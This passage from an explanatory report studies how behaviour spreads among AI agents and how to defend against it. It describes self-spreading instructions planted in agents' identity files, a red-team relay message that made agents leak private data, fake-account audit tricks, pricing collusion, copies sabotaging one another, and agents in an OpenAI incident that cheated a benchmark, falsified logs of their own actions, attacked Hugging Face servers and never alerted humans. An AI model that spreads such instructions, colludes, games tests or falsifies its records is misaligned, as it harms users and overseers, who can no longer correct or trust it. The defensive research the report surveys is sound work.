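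The game of chicken is the most directly relevant to conventions. It has two equilibria, and in each one player goes straight while the other gives way. Ordinary learners settled on either one, depending on the run, while the shaper consistently reached the one that favoured it. When two conventions divide the gains differently, self-interest alone can lead such an agent to push for the one its partners like less.

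Shaping can also fix a bad outcome, as it did in the stag hunt. Nine runs in ten ended with both agents hunting hare when there was no shaper, whereas all five runs with a shaper ended with both hunting stag. Shaping helped here because the shaper's interests matched its partner's.

These agents learned by changing their weights, which most deployed agents do not do during use. But an agent with fixed weights can still be steered if it has a memory. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes small sequence models that learned to recognise a partner's strategy within a 100-round game and adapt to it. The researchers then froze one model's weights and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to exploit the way the frozen one adapted during a game, extorting cooperation from it on unfair terms.

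When two extortioners trained against each other, they pushed each other to cooperate. This depended on varied training, since models that trained only against other learners, or that knew from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

Larger models can also be exploited. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise its own reward in a coin-dividing game against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B that used little reasoning. A hand of rock, paper or scissors decided which player valued the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model was winning, sometimes by misstating which hand beat which, and the larger model accepted these false claims.

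The same researchers trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that needs little enough compute to use with language models. These agents cooperated with cooperators and punished greed. A new agent trained to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of one of them learned to cooperate. A fixed strategy can therefore also steer a learner, provided it responds to what the learner does. The method is not yet reliable, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy play and an attempt with a different model family failed.

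### From one partner to a population

All of these experiments had two players. In a population, the strategist rarely meets any given learner, and the other agents undo much of its influence between meetings.

Suppose 23 learners playing x and one strategist playing y pair off at random in the basic game with a = 0.5. Each learner has a 1 in 23 chance of meeting the strategist in any round. A learner with a five-round memory switches only if it met the strategist in at least four of its last five rounds, and the chance of that is about 1 in 58,000. A learner that counts the whole history sees y in about 4% of its rounds, far below the 60% threshold, and will never switch however long the strategist persists.

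Choosing its partners helps the strategist only a little. It could convert a learner to y by playing it four times in a row. But when that learner goes back to playing the others, it plays y two or three more times, meets x each time and returns to x. Each agent it met is left with one y among its five memories, which isn't enough to make that agent switch.

Strategic play also adds little when learners simply count their partners' actions. A strategist that cannot choose its partners adds most to the count of y by playing y every time, as a committed agent does. The critical masses measured with committed agents should therefore be a fair guide to how many strategists it would take to tip such a population. A strategist has an advantage over a committed agent when it can choose whom to meet, make promises, or exploit learners that have more than two actions.

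A strategist can guarantee itself at least its Stackelberg value against one no-regret learner, but not always against several. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two such learners in which the strategist earns strictly less.

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 learners that met in random pairs and adjusted their behavior after every meeting. They used the stag hunt from the LOLA example and started the agents near an even mix of stag and hare. A population of ordinary learners settled on hare, while a population of LOLA learners settled on stag. In mixed populations, the LOLA learners got everyone to settle on stag only when they made up more than 86% of the agents. This threshold falls as the reward for stag rises, and reaches zero when two stag hunters get 2 each.

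Agents that always hunt stag would have worked far better than the LOLA learners. With these payoffs, ordinary learners move towards stag once more than 55.6% of the population's choices are stag. The population passes that point if about 11% of agents always hunt stag and the rest start by choosing it half the time. The LOLA learners were less effective because each pursued its own payoff against a partner it would probably never meet again, and nobody coordinated them to move the population.

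The 86% also comes from a population that started undecided, so it is not a critical mass for overturning an established convention. If everyone already hunts hare, p and q are both close to zero and the extra term in the LOLA slope is negative, so the opponent-aware learners would stay with hare too. The result also depends on random matching, as Bouteiller and colleagues point out. In lasting pairs, each LOLA learner would have time to steer its partner's learning.

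### Users who mislead their own agents

Ordinary users, not just hostile intruders, can steer how other agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who let no-regret learners act for them, as advertisers do when they enter their valuations into a bidding tool. They showed that users can often gain by lying to their own agents, because an agent's behaviour also determines what the other agents learn.

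Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one action is better for a user whatever the other side does. If the user reports its payoffs honestly, its agent learns to always play that action, the other agent learns the best reply, and the user gets 2 a round. If the user overstates what it earns from the worse action, its agent plays that action part of the time. The other agent then learns a reply that is better for the user, whose true payoff rises towards 3.5 as the lie grows. The lie works as a commitment that an honestly informed agent could not make. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a user with such a dominant action gains from misreporting whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the equilibrium under honest reports, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

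If every user does this, they may all lose. Kolumbus and Nisan worked out the case of two firms whose agents decide how much to produce:

| What the firms report to their agents | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report their true cost, 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 the truth | 1/32 | less than 1/36 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. When both understate, both overproduce, and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. Neither can gain by changing its report alone, so the firms are stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both, even though no attacker caused it. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

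In the basic game a user has no such motive, because honest agents that play x already give the user the highest payoff available. The alert monitors are more vulnerable, because their scores leave out what their owners care about. Suppose a manager judges one monitor's team by how short the team's queue is. If the team tells its monitor that every dismissal earns 151 extra points, the monitor gets 101 for dismissing when its partner escalates, compared with 100 for escalating too. Dismissing then scores higher whatever the partner does, and the other eleven monitors face one that is committed to dismissing.

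## Spread through messages and shared memory in realistic agent networks

Most of the agents described so far chose between two actions and remembered a few rounds. Deployed agents also write files, run programs and read one another's messages, so a bad instruction can pass between them as text. It can spread this way without a reward for matching or a critical mass, though the spread can create a critical mass.

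### Copying and coordinating

Suppose one of the twelve alert monitors writes in a shared log that transfers to a certain vendor are always safe to dismiss. A second monitor reads the entry, copies it into its own notes and repeats it to a third. The claim would now survive even if the first monitor shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the malicious form of this "cascading infection", in which harmful instructions spread through agents' messages and handoffs. It warns that a compromise can arrive from another organisation's agents, by a route the receiving organisation cannot see or control.

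Copying has a different threshold from a change of convention. Let i be the share of agents that carry the text. Each carrier meets c other agents a day, passes the text to each one that lacks it with probability p, and loses its own copy with probability r a day. The share of carriers then changes each day by

cpi(1 − i) − ri.

When i is small, this is roughly i(cp − r), so the text spreads whenever cp is larger than r, however few agents carry it at first. For the text to spread, a carrier must on average meet more than 1/p others before losing it. If cp is twice r, half the population ends up carrying the text.

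A convention rarely spreads when only a few agents in a large population start using it. If 1% of agents use a new word and the others follow the majority of their last five partners, only about one agent in 100,000 will remember enough uses of it to switch.

Copying can also supply the critical mass that starts a change of convention. Suppose six of the other eleven monitors believe the log entry, so that seven of the twelve now dismiss. Each monitor that still escalates has seven dismissers among its eleven possible partners, and each believer has six. Both numbers are more than half, so dismissing is now the best reply for everyone, and deleting the log entry would not bring escalation back.

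### Instructions that ask to be copied

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether ideas can spread this way. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise instructions that told an agent to adopt a belief or perform an action and then pass the instructions on. They kept the versions that spread best.

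In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One had the planted belief in its system prompt and could only send messages, while the others could also write files and run commands. Any other agent counted as converted only if its private memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end. Mostly harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

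When the planted agent could reach only one colleague, which then had to pass the belief on, few others adopted it. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the planted agent. However, some Gemini agents discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined, and later converts began such discussions among themselves. If agents acted on these threats, agents would start to benefit from joining, and a copied belief could become a convention.

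The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the researchers erased the conversation and kept only the agents' files. Each agent had a file describing its identity and goals, which went into its system prompt every time it started. Agents that had taken up the instructions then met new partners. The four planted actions ranged from saving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files, and all four spread among both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column below is 1/p. A carrier must meet more than this many partners for the instructions to spread.

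| Where the carrier kept the instructions | Partner took them up | Carrier failed to pass them on | Partner did not take them up | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, identity file | 61% | 1% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Later agents, identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Later agents, another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

Instructions in an ordinary file spread poorly, mainly because the agents carrying them overlooked or ignored them the next time they started. An identity file that the agent can edit is therefore a serious weakness, because a stranger's text saved there becomes part of the agent's own standing instructions.

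The content often changed as it spread. A call for AI rights became a practice of treating the next agent as real, and an argument for American dominance became a remark about the software the agents ran on. These weakened versions spread just as well as the originals. In a naming game, an agent that alters the word fails to match its partner and loses points, but nothing penalises an agent for paraphrasing a belief. The versions that kept their meaning usually included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

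In the chain experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the target's identity file stopped the spread completely. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new instructions against it, and warned agents often persuaded the carrier to remove the instructions from its own file. Agents with tasks to do also spread the instructions less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot.

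The same methods failed on a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Agents there were more suspicious, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts diluted the message. The researchers had some success only with a hybrid method that used a conventional computer virus to overwrite the identity file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread messages this way, but none was very successful.

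Each of these outbreaks started with one agent by design, but the outcome depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the planted actions even when it was the first carrier, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Shared training may also explain why the successful messages oddly focused on consciousness, persistence and "resonance". These themes were about as common in freshly generated messages as in the evolved ones, so they came largely from the model that wrote them. Removing them usually made the harmful messages less effective.

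### Attacks on a live network

Those agents mostly began with empty workspaces and no history. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been interacting for weeks. Each agent represented a person, ran on a GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-class model, and was activated every few minutes to post in forums, send messages or trade. Agents voted on one another's posts, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

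In the test of propagation, the attacker sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to disclose private data and forward the instructions to an agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then, that one message had used more than 100 model calls at the victims' expense. The agents copied one another, but their behavior wasn't a convention because no agent gained anything by doing what the others did.

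The amplification test came closer to a convention. The attacker manipulated one agent into accusing another of suspicious behaviour, then nudged a few others to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The manipulated agent wrote 108, and the other 41 averaged nearly five each. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Because votes affected access to tools, agents could benefit from agreeing with the crowd. A few agents were enough to start the pile-on, but one case cannot show whether others joined to protect their scores or because they believed the claim.

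The third attack took control of how agents checked claims. Three fake accounts contacted an agent about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One summarised its private conversations with five real partners after the three accounts contacted it within eight seconds. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which had the same weakness as the editable identity file.

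A critical-mass threshold also protects a network less when an attacker can create fake accounts. If 25% of participants could overturn a convention, an attacker would need to add about 33 accounts to a network of 100 sound agents. Where registration is free, adding them may be easier than persuading a single real agent.

The agents ran on several related models, so common training may have made many of them willing to follow another agent's instructions. That training doesn't explain why they all turned against the same innocent agent, because the attacker chose the target. Microsoft Research saw a small fraction of agents adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

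### Bad outcomes without a planted agent

Some harmful group behaviour arises without an attacker. In pricing experiments from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

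The evidence for collusion is how far the price stays above cost. Equal prices alone would not prove it, since sellers that undercut one another down to cost also end up at the same price. A public board makes a high price easier to maintain. Suppose four sellers share a market equally and each earn a profit of 1 per round. A seller that undercuts slightly earns nearly 4 in one round, but the others see its price at once. If they respond by cutting their prices to cost, the undercutter earns nothing more, and it would have earned as much by keeping its price high for four rounds.

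One seller may have suggested a high price first, but any of the others might have done so, since they had the same incentives and similar training. A single seller committed to undercutting the others would end this convention, and customers would benefit.

Agents can behave alike without influencing one another. When 30 agents running on the same model started a programming project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity all began resubmitting their jobs automatically. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that one agent had set a bad example for the rest.

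Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, but group members either didn't share the facts that only they knew or didn't press them against the apparent consensus. An attacker could probably exploit this by placing a false claim where every agent will read it before the discussion starts.

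Giving more weight to what a lone agent says would help those groups, but it would also give a liar more influence. In a second test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, without being warned that any might be unreliable. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped, so its lies eventually conflicted with accurate reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

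Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem but worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so an agent can improve at both by getting better at judging whom to trust.

Bad behaviour can also spread through retaliation. In one experiment, three copies of a model, unaware of one another, each had to translate the same program into a different language. These conflicting orders started fights among copies of every model tested. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. The model largely determined how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

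### Agent-only social platforms

Moltbook has more than two million registered agents, enough to look for conventions that nobody designed. Li and colleagues found that these agents barely influenced one another. The average content of posts soon became almost constant from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from one another. A stable average can look like a shared norm even when each agent is only following its own prompt and training. They also found no lasting leaders, so no agent stayed in a position to steer the rest.

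Some behaviour appeared to spread on Moltbook, including talk of machine consciousness and an invented religion. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six such behaviours to the accounts that started them, using the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those directed by people. None of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed strong signs of human involvement.

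When the platform restarted, people had to reconnect their agents by hand, which gave a rough test of whether the behaviour could continue without its source. Posts hostile to humans fell by a factor of about seven, while posts about secret languages changed by a factor of only 1.55. The hostility seems to have depended on people who kept promoting it, though the restart may also have changed which agents were present. In such cases the committed agent is a person, and the behaviour fades when that person stops promoting it.

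On Chirper.ai, another platform for agents, toxic replies do follow toxic posts. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) reconstructed the histories of about 75,000 agents and labelled the most toxic tenth of all texts as toxic. The more posts an agent had answered, the more likely it was to write toxic replies, especially if those posts were toxic. But many toxic replies were to non-toxic posts.

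These figures are weak evidence that toxicity is contagious. The platform does not record what an agent has read, so Coppolillo and colleagues counted only the posts it chose to answer, and an agent with a hostile personality may seek out hostile posts. The number of toxic replies was almost as closely correlated with the number of harmless posts answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic ones (0.749), which suggests that very active agents produce more replies of every kind. The study doesn't show that a few agents started the toxicity, and the personalities that users wrote for their agents could explain much of it.

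### The OpenAI agents incident

The agents at OpenAI that jointly tried to cheat on a benchmark in July 2026 influenced one another far more. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

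OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate hacking tasks, many of them accidentally impossible, and meant to isolate the agents from one another. But the agents all installed software from the same store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents found the main message board, and roughly 90% of those were copies of one internal research model.

One agent founded that board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help, and 53 agents had posted on it within three hours. But other agents had begun using a different board about five hours earlier. The founder influenced where the agents met, but they would probably have met somewhere anyway.

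A second agent had more influence over what they did. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

Through the notes, agents also spread the false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had concluded this from the benchmark's paper, but OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the answer to any task, yet they spent days trying to get around the supposed check and had found no general way to do so by 13 July.

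Some habits on the board were conventions in the strict sense. A personal mailbox, for example, is useful only if others post to it. The first one, created on 9 July, stayed empty. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently. That mailbox slowly filled, other agents copied the format, and by 13 July the board held more than 19,000 mailbox messages. Agents also developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's actions, and often followed them. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, a single veto stopped it.

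Agents copied techniques from one another, but only when someone had packaged them well. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but their methods did not spread. A later version that came with reusable code became popular. About 7% of the transcripts eventually contained falsified entries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents became more capable by using exploits that others had shared, which gave them a reason to copy whether or not they cared about conforming.

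The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Most agents seem to have joined in response to this promising news rather than in a cascade, where agents join because others have joined. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave information about or access to the scorer as a reason, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers (an agent could give several reasons). These stated reasons may leave out some social influence.

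Social pressure is clearer in other cases. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. One promised to run such an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but seems to have decided to go ahead after a second agent urged it to honour its commitment. A third recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

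Common training may explain much of this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but studying the effects of that training was outside the investigation's scope. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, which was erased on 6 July when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store. New agents started running on 7 July, and by the next afternoon some were leaving messages too. They could not have copied the habit from the erased board, so it probably came from their training and the situation they shared.

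## Defences and what they cost

Most defences against tipping make the current convention harder to change, so they also make a population slower to abandon a convention that turns out to be harmful. The exceptions are defences that favour one particular convention, and they work only if the designer has picked the right one.

### Payoffs and decision rules

A designer can reward agents more for following the good convention. Currently, each of the twelve alert monitors does best to dismiss once more than half of its partners dismiss. If a match on escalating earned 250 points instead of 100, that share would have to exceed two thirds. In the simple model of agents that remember five interactions, the critical mass for switching to dismissing then rises from 17% to 40%, and the critical mass for switching back falls from 17% to 3%. But if the doubtful alerts turn out to be harmless, the bonus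 keeps the monitors escalating them and wasting analysts' time.

*A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* works out what such a bonus can cost under attack. The operator makes log-linear learners behave as if the advantage of x were larger than its true value, a. In a broad attack, the adversary gives every agent one fake neighbour that always plays x or always plays y. In a focused attack, it takes over chosen agents and fixes their actions permanently. For a = 0.3, the paper's formulas give these worst losses over all networks, as shares of the best total payoff still possible:

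| Advantage the agents act on | Worst loss, broad attack | Worst loss, focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the true value) | 62% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 35% |
| Just above 1.5 | 0% | 48% |

Exaggerating x's advantage stops fake neighbours from swaying any agent, but it also makes agents keep playing x when they should switch to y. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, and the adversary has fixed two of them on y and one on x. The agent would get 2 from playing y and 1.3 from playing x. If it acts as though x's advantage were 1.1, it expects 2.1 from x, so it plays x and loses 35% of the payoff it could have had.

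When nobody attacks, the exaggeration does no harm in this model, because "all x" is the long-run outcome for any positive advantage. But if the operator is wrong about which convention is better, the exaggeration would do harm whether or not anyone attacks.

Choosing the exaggeration at random helps when the adversary must attack without knowing which value is in use. If the operator then uses the true value half the time and a value just above 1.5 the other half, the worst average loss is 31% from a broad attack and 24% from a focused one. A fixed setting that also limits the loss from a focused attack to 24% allows a 42% loss from a broad one.

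Designing the network raises a similar problem, since the best layout depends on what the adversary wants. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* compares an advertiser, which wants as many agents as possible to play y, with a malicious adversary, which wants the lowest total payoff. The operator has a fixed number of links and must arrange them before the attack. In one example with three possible layouts, the best choices are:

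| Fake neighbours | Against an advertiser | Against a malicious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 117 | One long chain | One long chain |
| 117 to 182 | One dense cluster | Separate pairs |
| 183 or more | Separate pairs | Separate pairs |

The dense cluster leaves many agents without any links. An advertiser targets those agents first, because it needs only one fake neighbour to convert each of them. A malicious adversary attacks the cluster, where all the payoffs are. Planning for the worst therefore sacrifices little when the adversary is weak, but a wrong guess about the aims of a moderately strong one does a lot of harm.

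It is less clear how much network layout can help with language models. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then simulated populations of up to 10,000. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where populations ended up. Each exchange shifted average confidence slightly, in a direction that depended on the model and the wording. For four of the eight models, populations became confident of false claims whatever the network.

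This need not contradict the large effects of network position that Passaro and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Passaro and colleagues also found that the same word usually won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. The network mainly changed how many committed agents it took to overturn that word. A good network layout may therefore help against planted agents but do little about a population's own drift.

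Sparse networks were usually easier to tip and slower to agree. With four neighbours each, QwQ-32B agents took up to twelve times as long to reach a convention as when fully connected. With sixteen, they took at most 1.8 times as long. A modest number of links therefore provides much of the benefit of a dense network.

### Fixed protocols

Engineers have long known how to make a group of computers agree when some are faulty. The standard problem is Byzantine agreement, named after a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A faulty member may do anything, including lie. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classic theorem that, if all members can communicate with each other, a protocol can guarantee agreement despite f faulty members only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. Twelve monitors could therefore tolerate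 up to three faulty ones.

A common protocol tolerates up to f faulty members in a group of 3f + 1 by requiring 2f + 1 votes for any decision. The faulty members cannot block a decision by staying silent, because 2f + 1 sound members remain. Two contradictory decisions would need 4f + 2 votes, so at least f + 1 members would have to vote for both. At least one of them would be sound, and sound members never vote for both. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) applies this argument to language models with weighted votes, and its proofs hold only while at most a third of the models are faulty.

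The guarantee doesn't hold for open-ended learners because it assumes that sound members stay sound. If a bad monitor has taught the other eleven to dismiss alerts, they can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree to dismiss, because the protocol protects only the votes and not what the agents learn between them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, but in a network of agents that number can grow as an infection spreads.

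Language models also fail to agree in cases where, by the theorem, a suitable protocol exists. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on one of their own starting numbers, with nothing at stake. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. Adding faulty agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a bad number.

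When the prompt mentioned that faulty agents might exist, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, however, a short warning completely stopped self-spreading instructions. Whether a warning is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the agents also need to agree.

Filtering the proposals that agents see works better than warning the agents. Anand and Pappas had 15 honest copies of a small Llama model choose a number from 0 to 50, and removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them. With two faulty agents, agreement rose from 10% of runs to 100%, and with four, from 30% to 100%, though each figure comes from only ten runs. Removing six proposals from each end worked just as well, so the operator needs to know only an upper limit on the number of faulty agents. However, the faulty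 agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing moderate values could get past it.

The same filter would affect a convention with two options. Suppose each monitor sees the other eleven decisions after the system has removed three from each end. If three partners dismiss and eight escalate, the monitor sees five escalations, so the three that dismissed have no influence. But if eight partners wrongly dismiss and three escalate because they have noticed the mistake, the filter removes those three decisions.

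Other schemes give some agents more weight. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weighted answers by confidence and reported good results with six faulty agents out of seven. The "faulty" agents were weaker models making honest mistakes, so this result doesn't overturn the theorem. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models get them right and weak ones often don't.

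Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a version of this scheme against one attacker that always claimed full confidence. In a fully connected group of seven, which also included two weaker models, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Their own scheme, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores the worst, kept accuracy at 69.5%. With seven agents and three rounds of discussion, it needs 49 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers alone. It also needs questions whose answers an agent can check, which a convention doesn't provide because neither Q nor M is the correct letter.

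In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) separates the agents that write answers from those that score them, so no single leader can stall the group. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts, but honest agents worded their reasons so differently that a filter based on similarity of meaning could not pick out the corrupted ones.

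Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol. When honest agents were split five to three, two attackers could join the smaller side and create a tie. The published tie-break rule then decided the tie in the attackers' favour, and the protocol certified the result as valid.

### Committed good agents

A few stubborn agents who keep using the old convention might protect it against a few who push a new one. In *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) extended the minimal naming game to two groups of stubborn agents, each committed to a different word. In a simulated network of 200 agents that mostly used the old word, that word stayed in place when 10% of agents were committed to each word. With 12.5% committed to the new word and 10% to the old one, the population switched within 250 steps.

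Adding defenders is inefficient in this model. Attackers need to make up about 9.8% of a large population when there are no defenders, and 16.2% when defenders also make up 16.2%. Each defender therefore forces the attacker to add only about 0.4 agents on average.

When more than 16.2% of the population is committed to each word, tipping disappears, but the population can no longer settle on one word. If 20% are committed to each, the equations lead to a lasting split among the uncommitted 60%: 23% of the population knows only the first word, 23% only the second and 14% both.

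The equations are symmetric in the two words, so committed agents protect a bad convention as well as they protect a good one. If an operator plants defenders of a convention that later turns out to be the wrong one, changing it will take more committed agents than it would have without them. The operator could keep the ability to switch the defenders to another convention, but an intruder who gained that ability would control a committed minority that is already in place.

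The effect of committed cooperators also depends on the game. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019), committed cooperators making up about 15% of a simulated population led all the other agents to cooperate in a stag hunt. In a game like chicken, the other agents exploited the committed cooperators, and cooperated less when there were more of them to exploit.

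Experiments with language models have found both effects. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed programs that always gave everything in groups of ten that shared a common fund. According to their statistical model, the other agents' contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round when the group had no such program, barely changed when it had one, and rose by about 1 point when it had two. But when these programs were present, the agents gave less relative to what they expected from the others. Little of the cooperation carried over when each agent then played once with nine strangers.

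In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3-14B agent to argue for cooperation and placed it in a team of five that voted on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the agent could state its vote but not its reasons, the rate was only 38%, so most of the gain came from persuasion. The method would presumably also work for an attacker who trained an agent to argue for defection.

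### Identity and entry limits

All these thresholds depend on the number of agents, so an attacker who can create enough fake ones can pass any of them. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is possible under almost any realistic assumptions. An attacker would need 50 fake agents to break the Byzantine limit in a network of 100 sound ones, which would cost $500 at a registration fee of $10 per agent.

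Capping each operator's share of interactions is a stronger defence than counting agents. If no operator's agents could take part in more than 5% of interactions, a critical mass of 17% would require at least four operators working together. The cap would also limit the advantage of owning a hub, because it applies to interactions rather than to the number of agents. But it requires a way to verify who runs each agent, which reduces privacy, and an attacker can get round it by taking over other people's agents.

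Entry limits also slow recovery. One of the remedies Magistrali and Shani tested was replacing attackers with new honest agents, which would probably help less in a network that admits newcomers slowly or gives them little weight at first.

### Diversity of models

Byzantine protocols tolerate only a limited number of failures, but copies of one model can all fail at once. Suppose each of twelve monitors misjudges one alert in ten. If their mistakes are independent, at least seven misjudge the same alert about once in 20,000 alerts. If they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, all twelve misjudge one alert in ten. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore requires a mixture of models among the agents that approve a decision. It also warns that models from different families may share training data, so their mistakes remain partly correlated.

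The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some support for model diversity, since about 90% of the agents on the message board were copies of one model. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some models were also much more susceptible to planted instructions than others, so a mixed population would probably contain some agents that refuse to pass such instructions on.

However, mixing models can make a convention easier to tip. In the simple model with a memory of five, a population in which everyone switches after three uses of the new word has a critical mass of 17%. If half the agents switch after two uses and half after four, the average is still three, but the critical mass drops to about 7.5%. The more easily influenced half switches first, and its use of the new word then leads the other half to switch. One bad monitor among twelve (8.3%) would exceed that threshold. Because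 the model is symmetric, the population would be equally easy to tip back.

Differences between models do not stop persuasion either. The Qwen agent trained by Hsing and colleagues raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%. When Minegishi and colleagues ran naming games with a mix of models, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label, so one model may set the convention for all the others.

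A better reason to mix models is that their biases might oppose each other, which would leave no convention weak enough for one agent to overturn. This is untested, because experiments so far have measured critical masses only in populations of a single model.

### Testing populations

Tests of a single model miss much of how a population behaves, as the reversed preferences of the naming-game groups showed. Auditors could test a whole population using the method of Passaro and colleagues. They would start from the convention the agents are supposed to keep, add committed agents at different places in the network and count how many are needed to overturn that convention. They should also test the switch back to the original convention, and remove the committed agents afterwards to see whether the population recovers.

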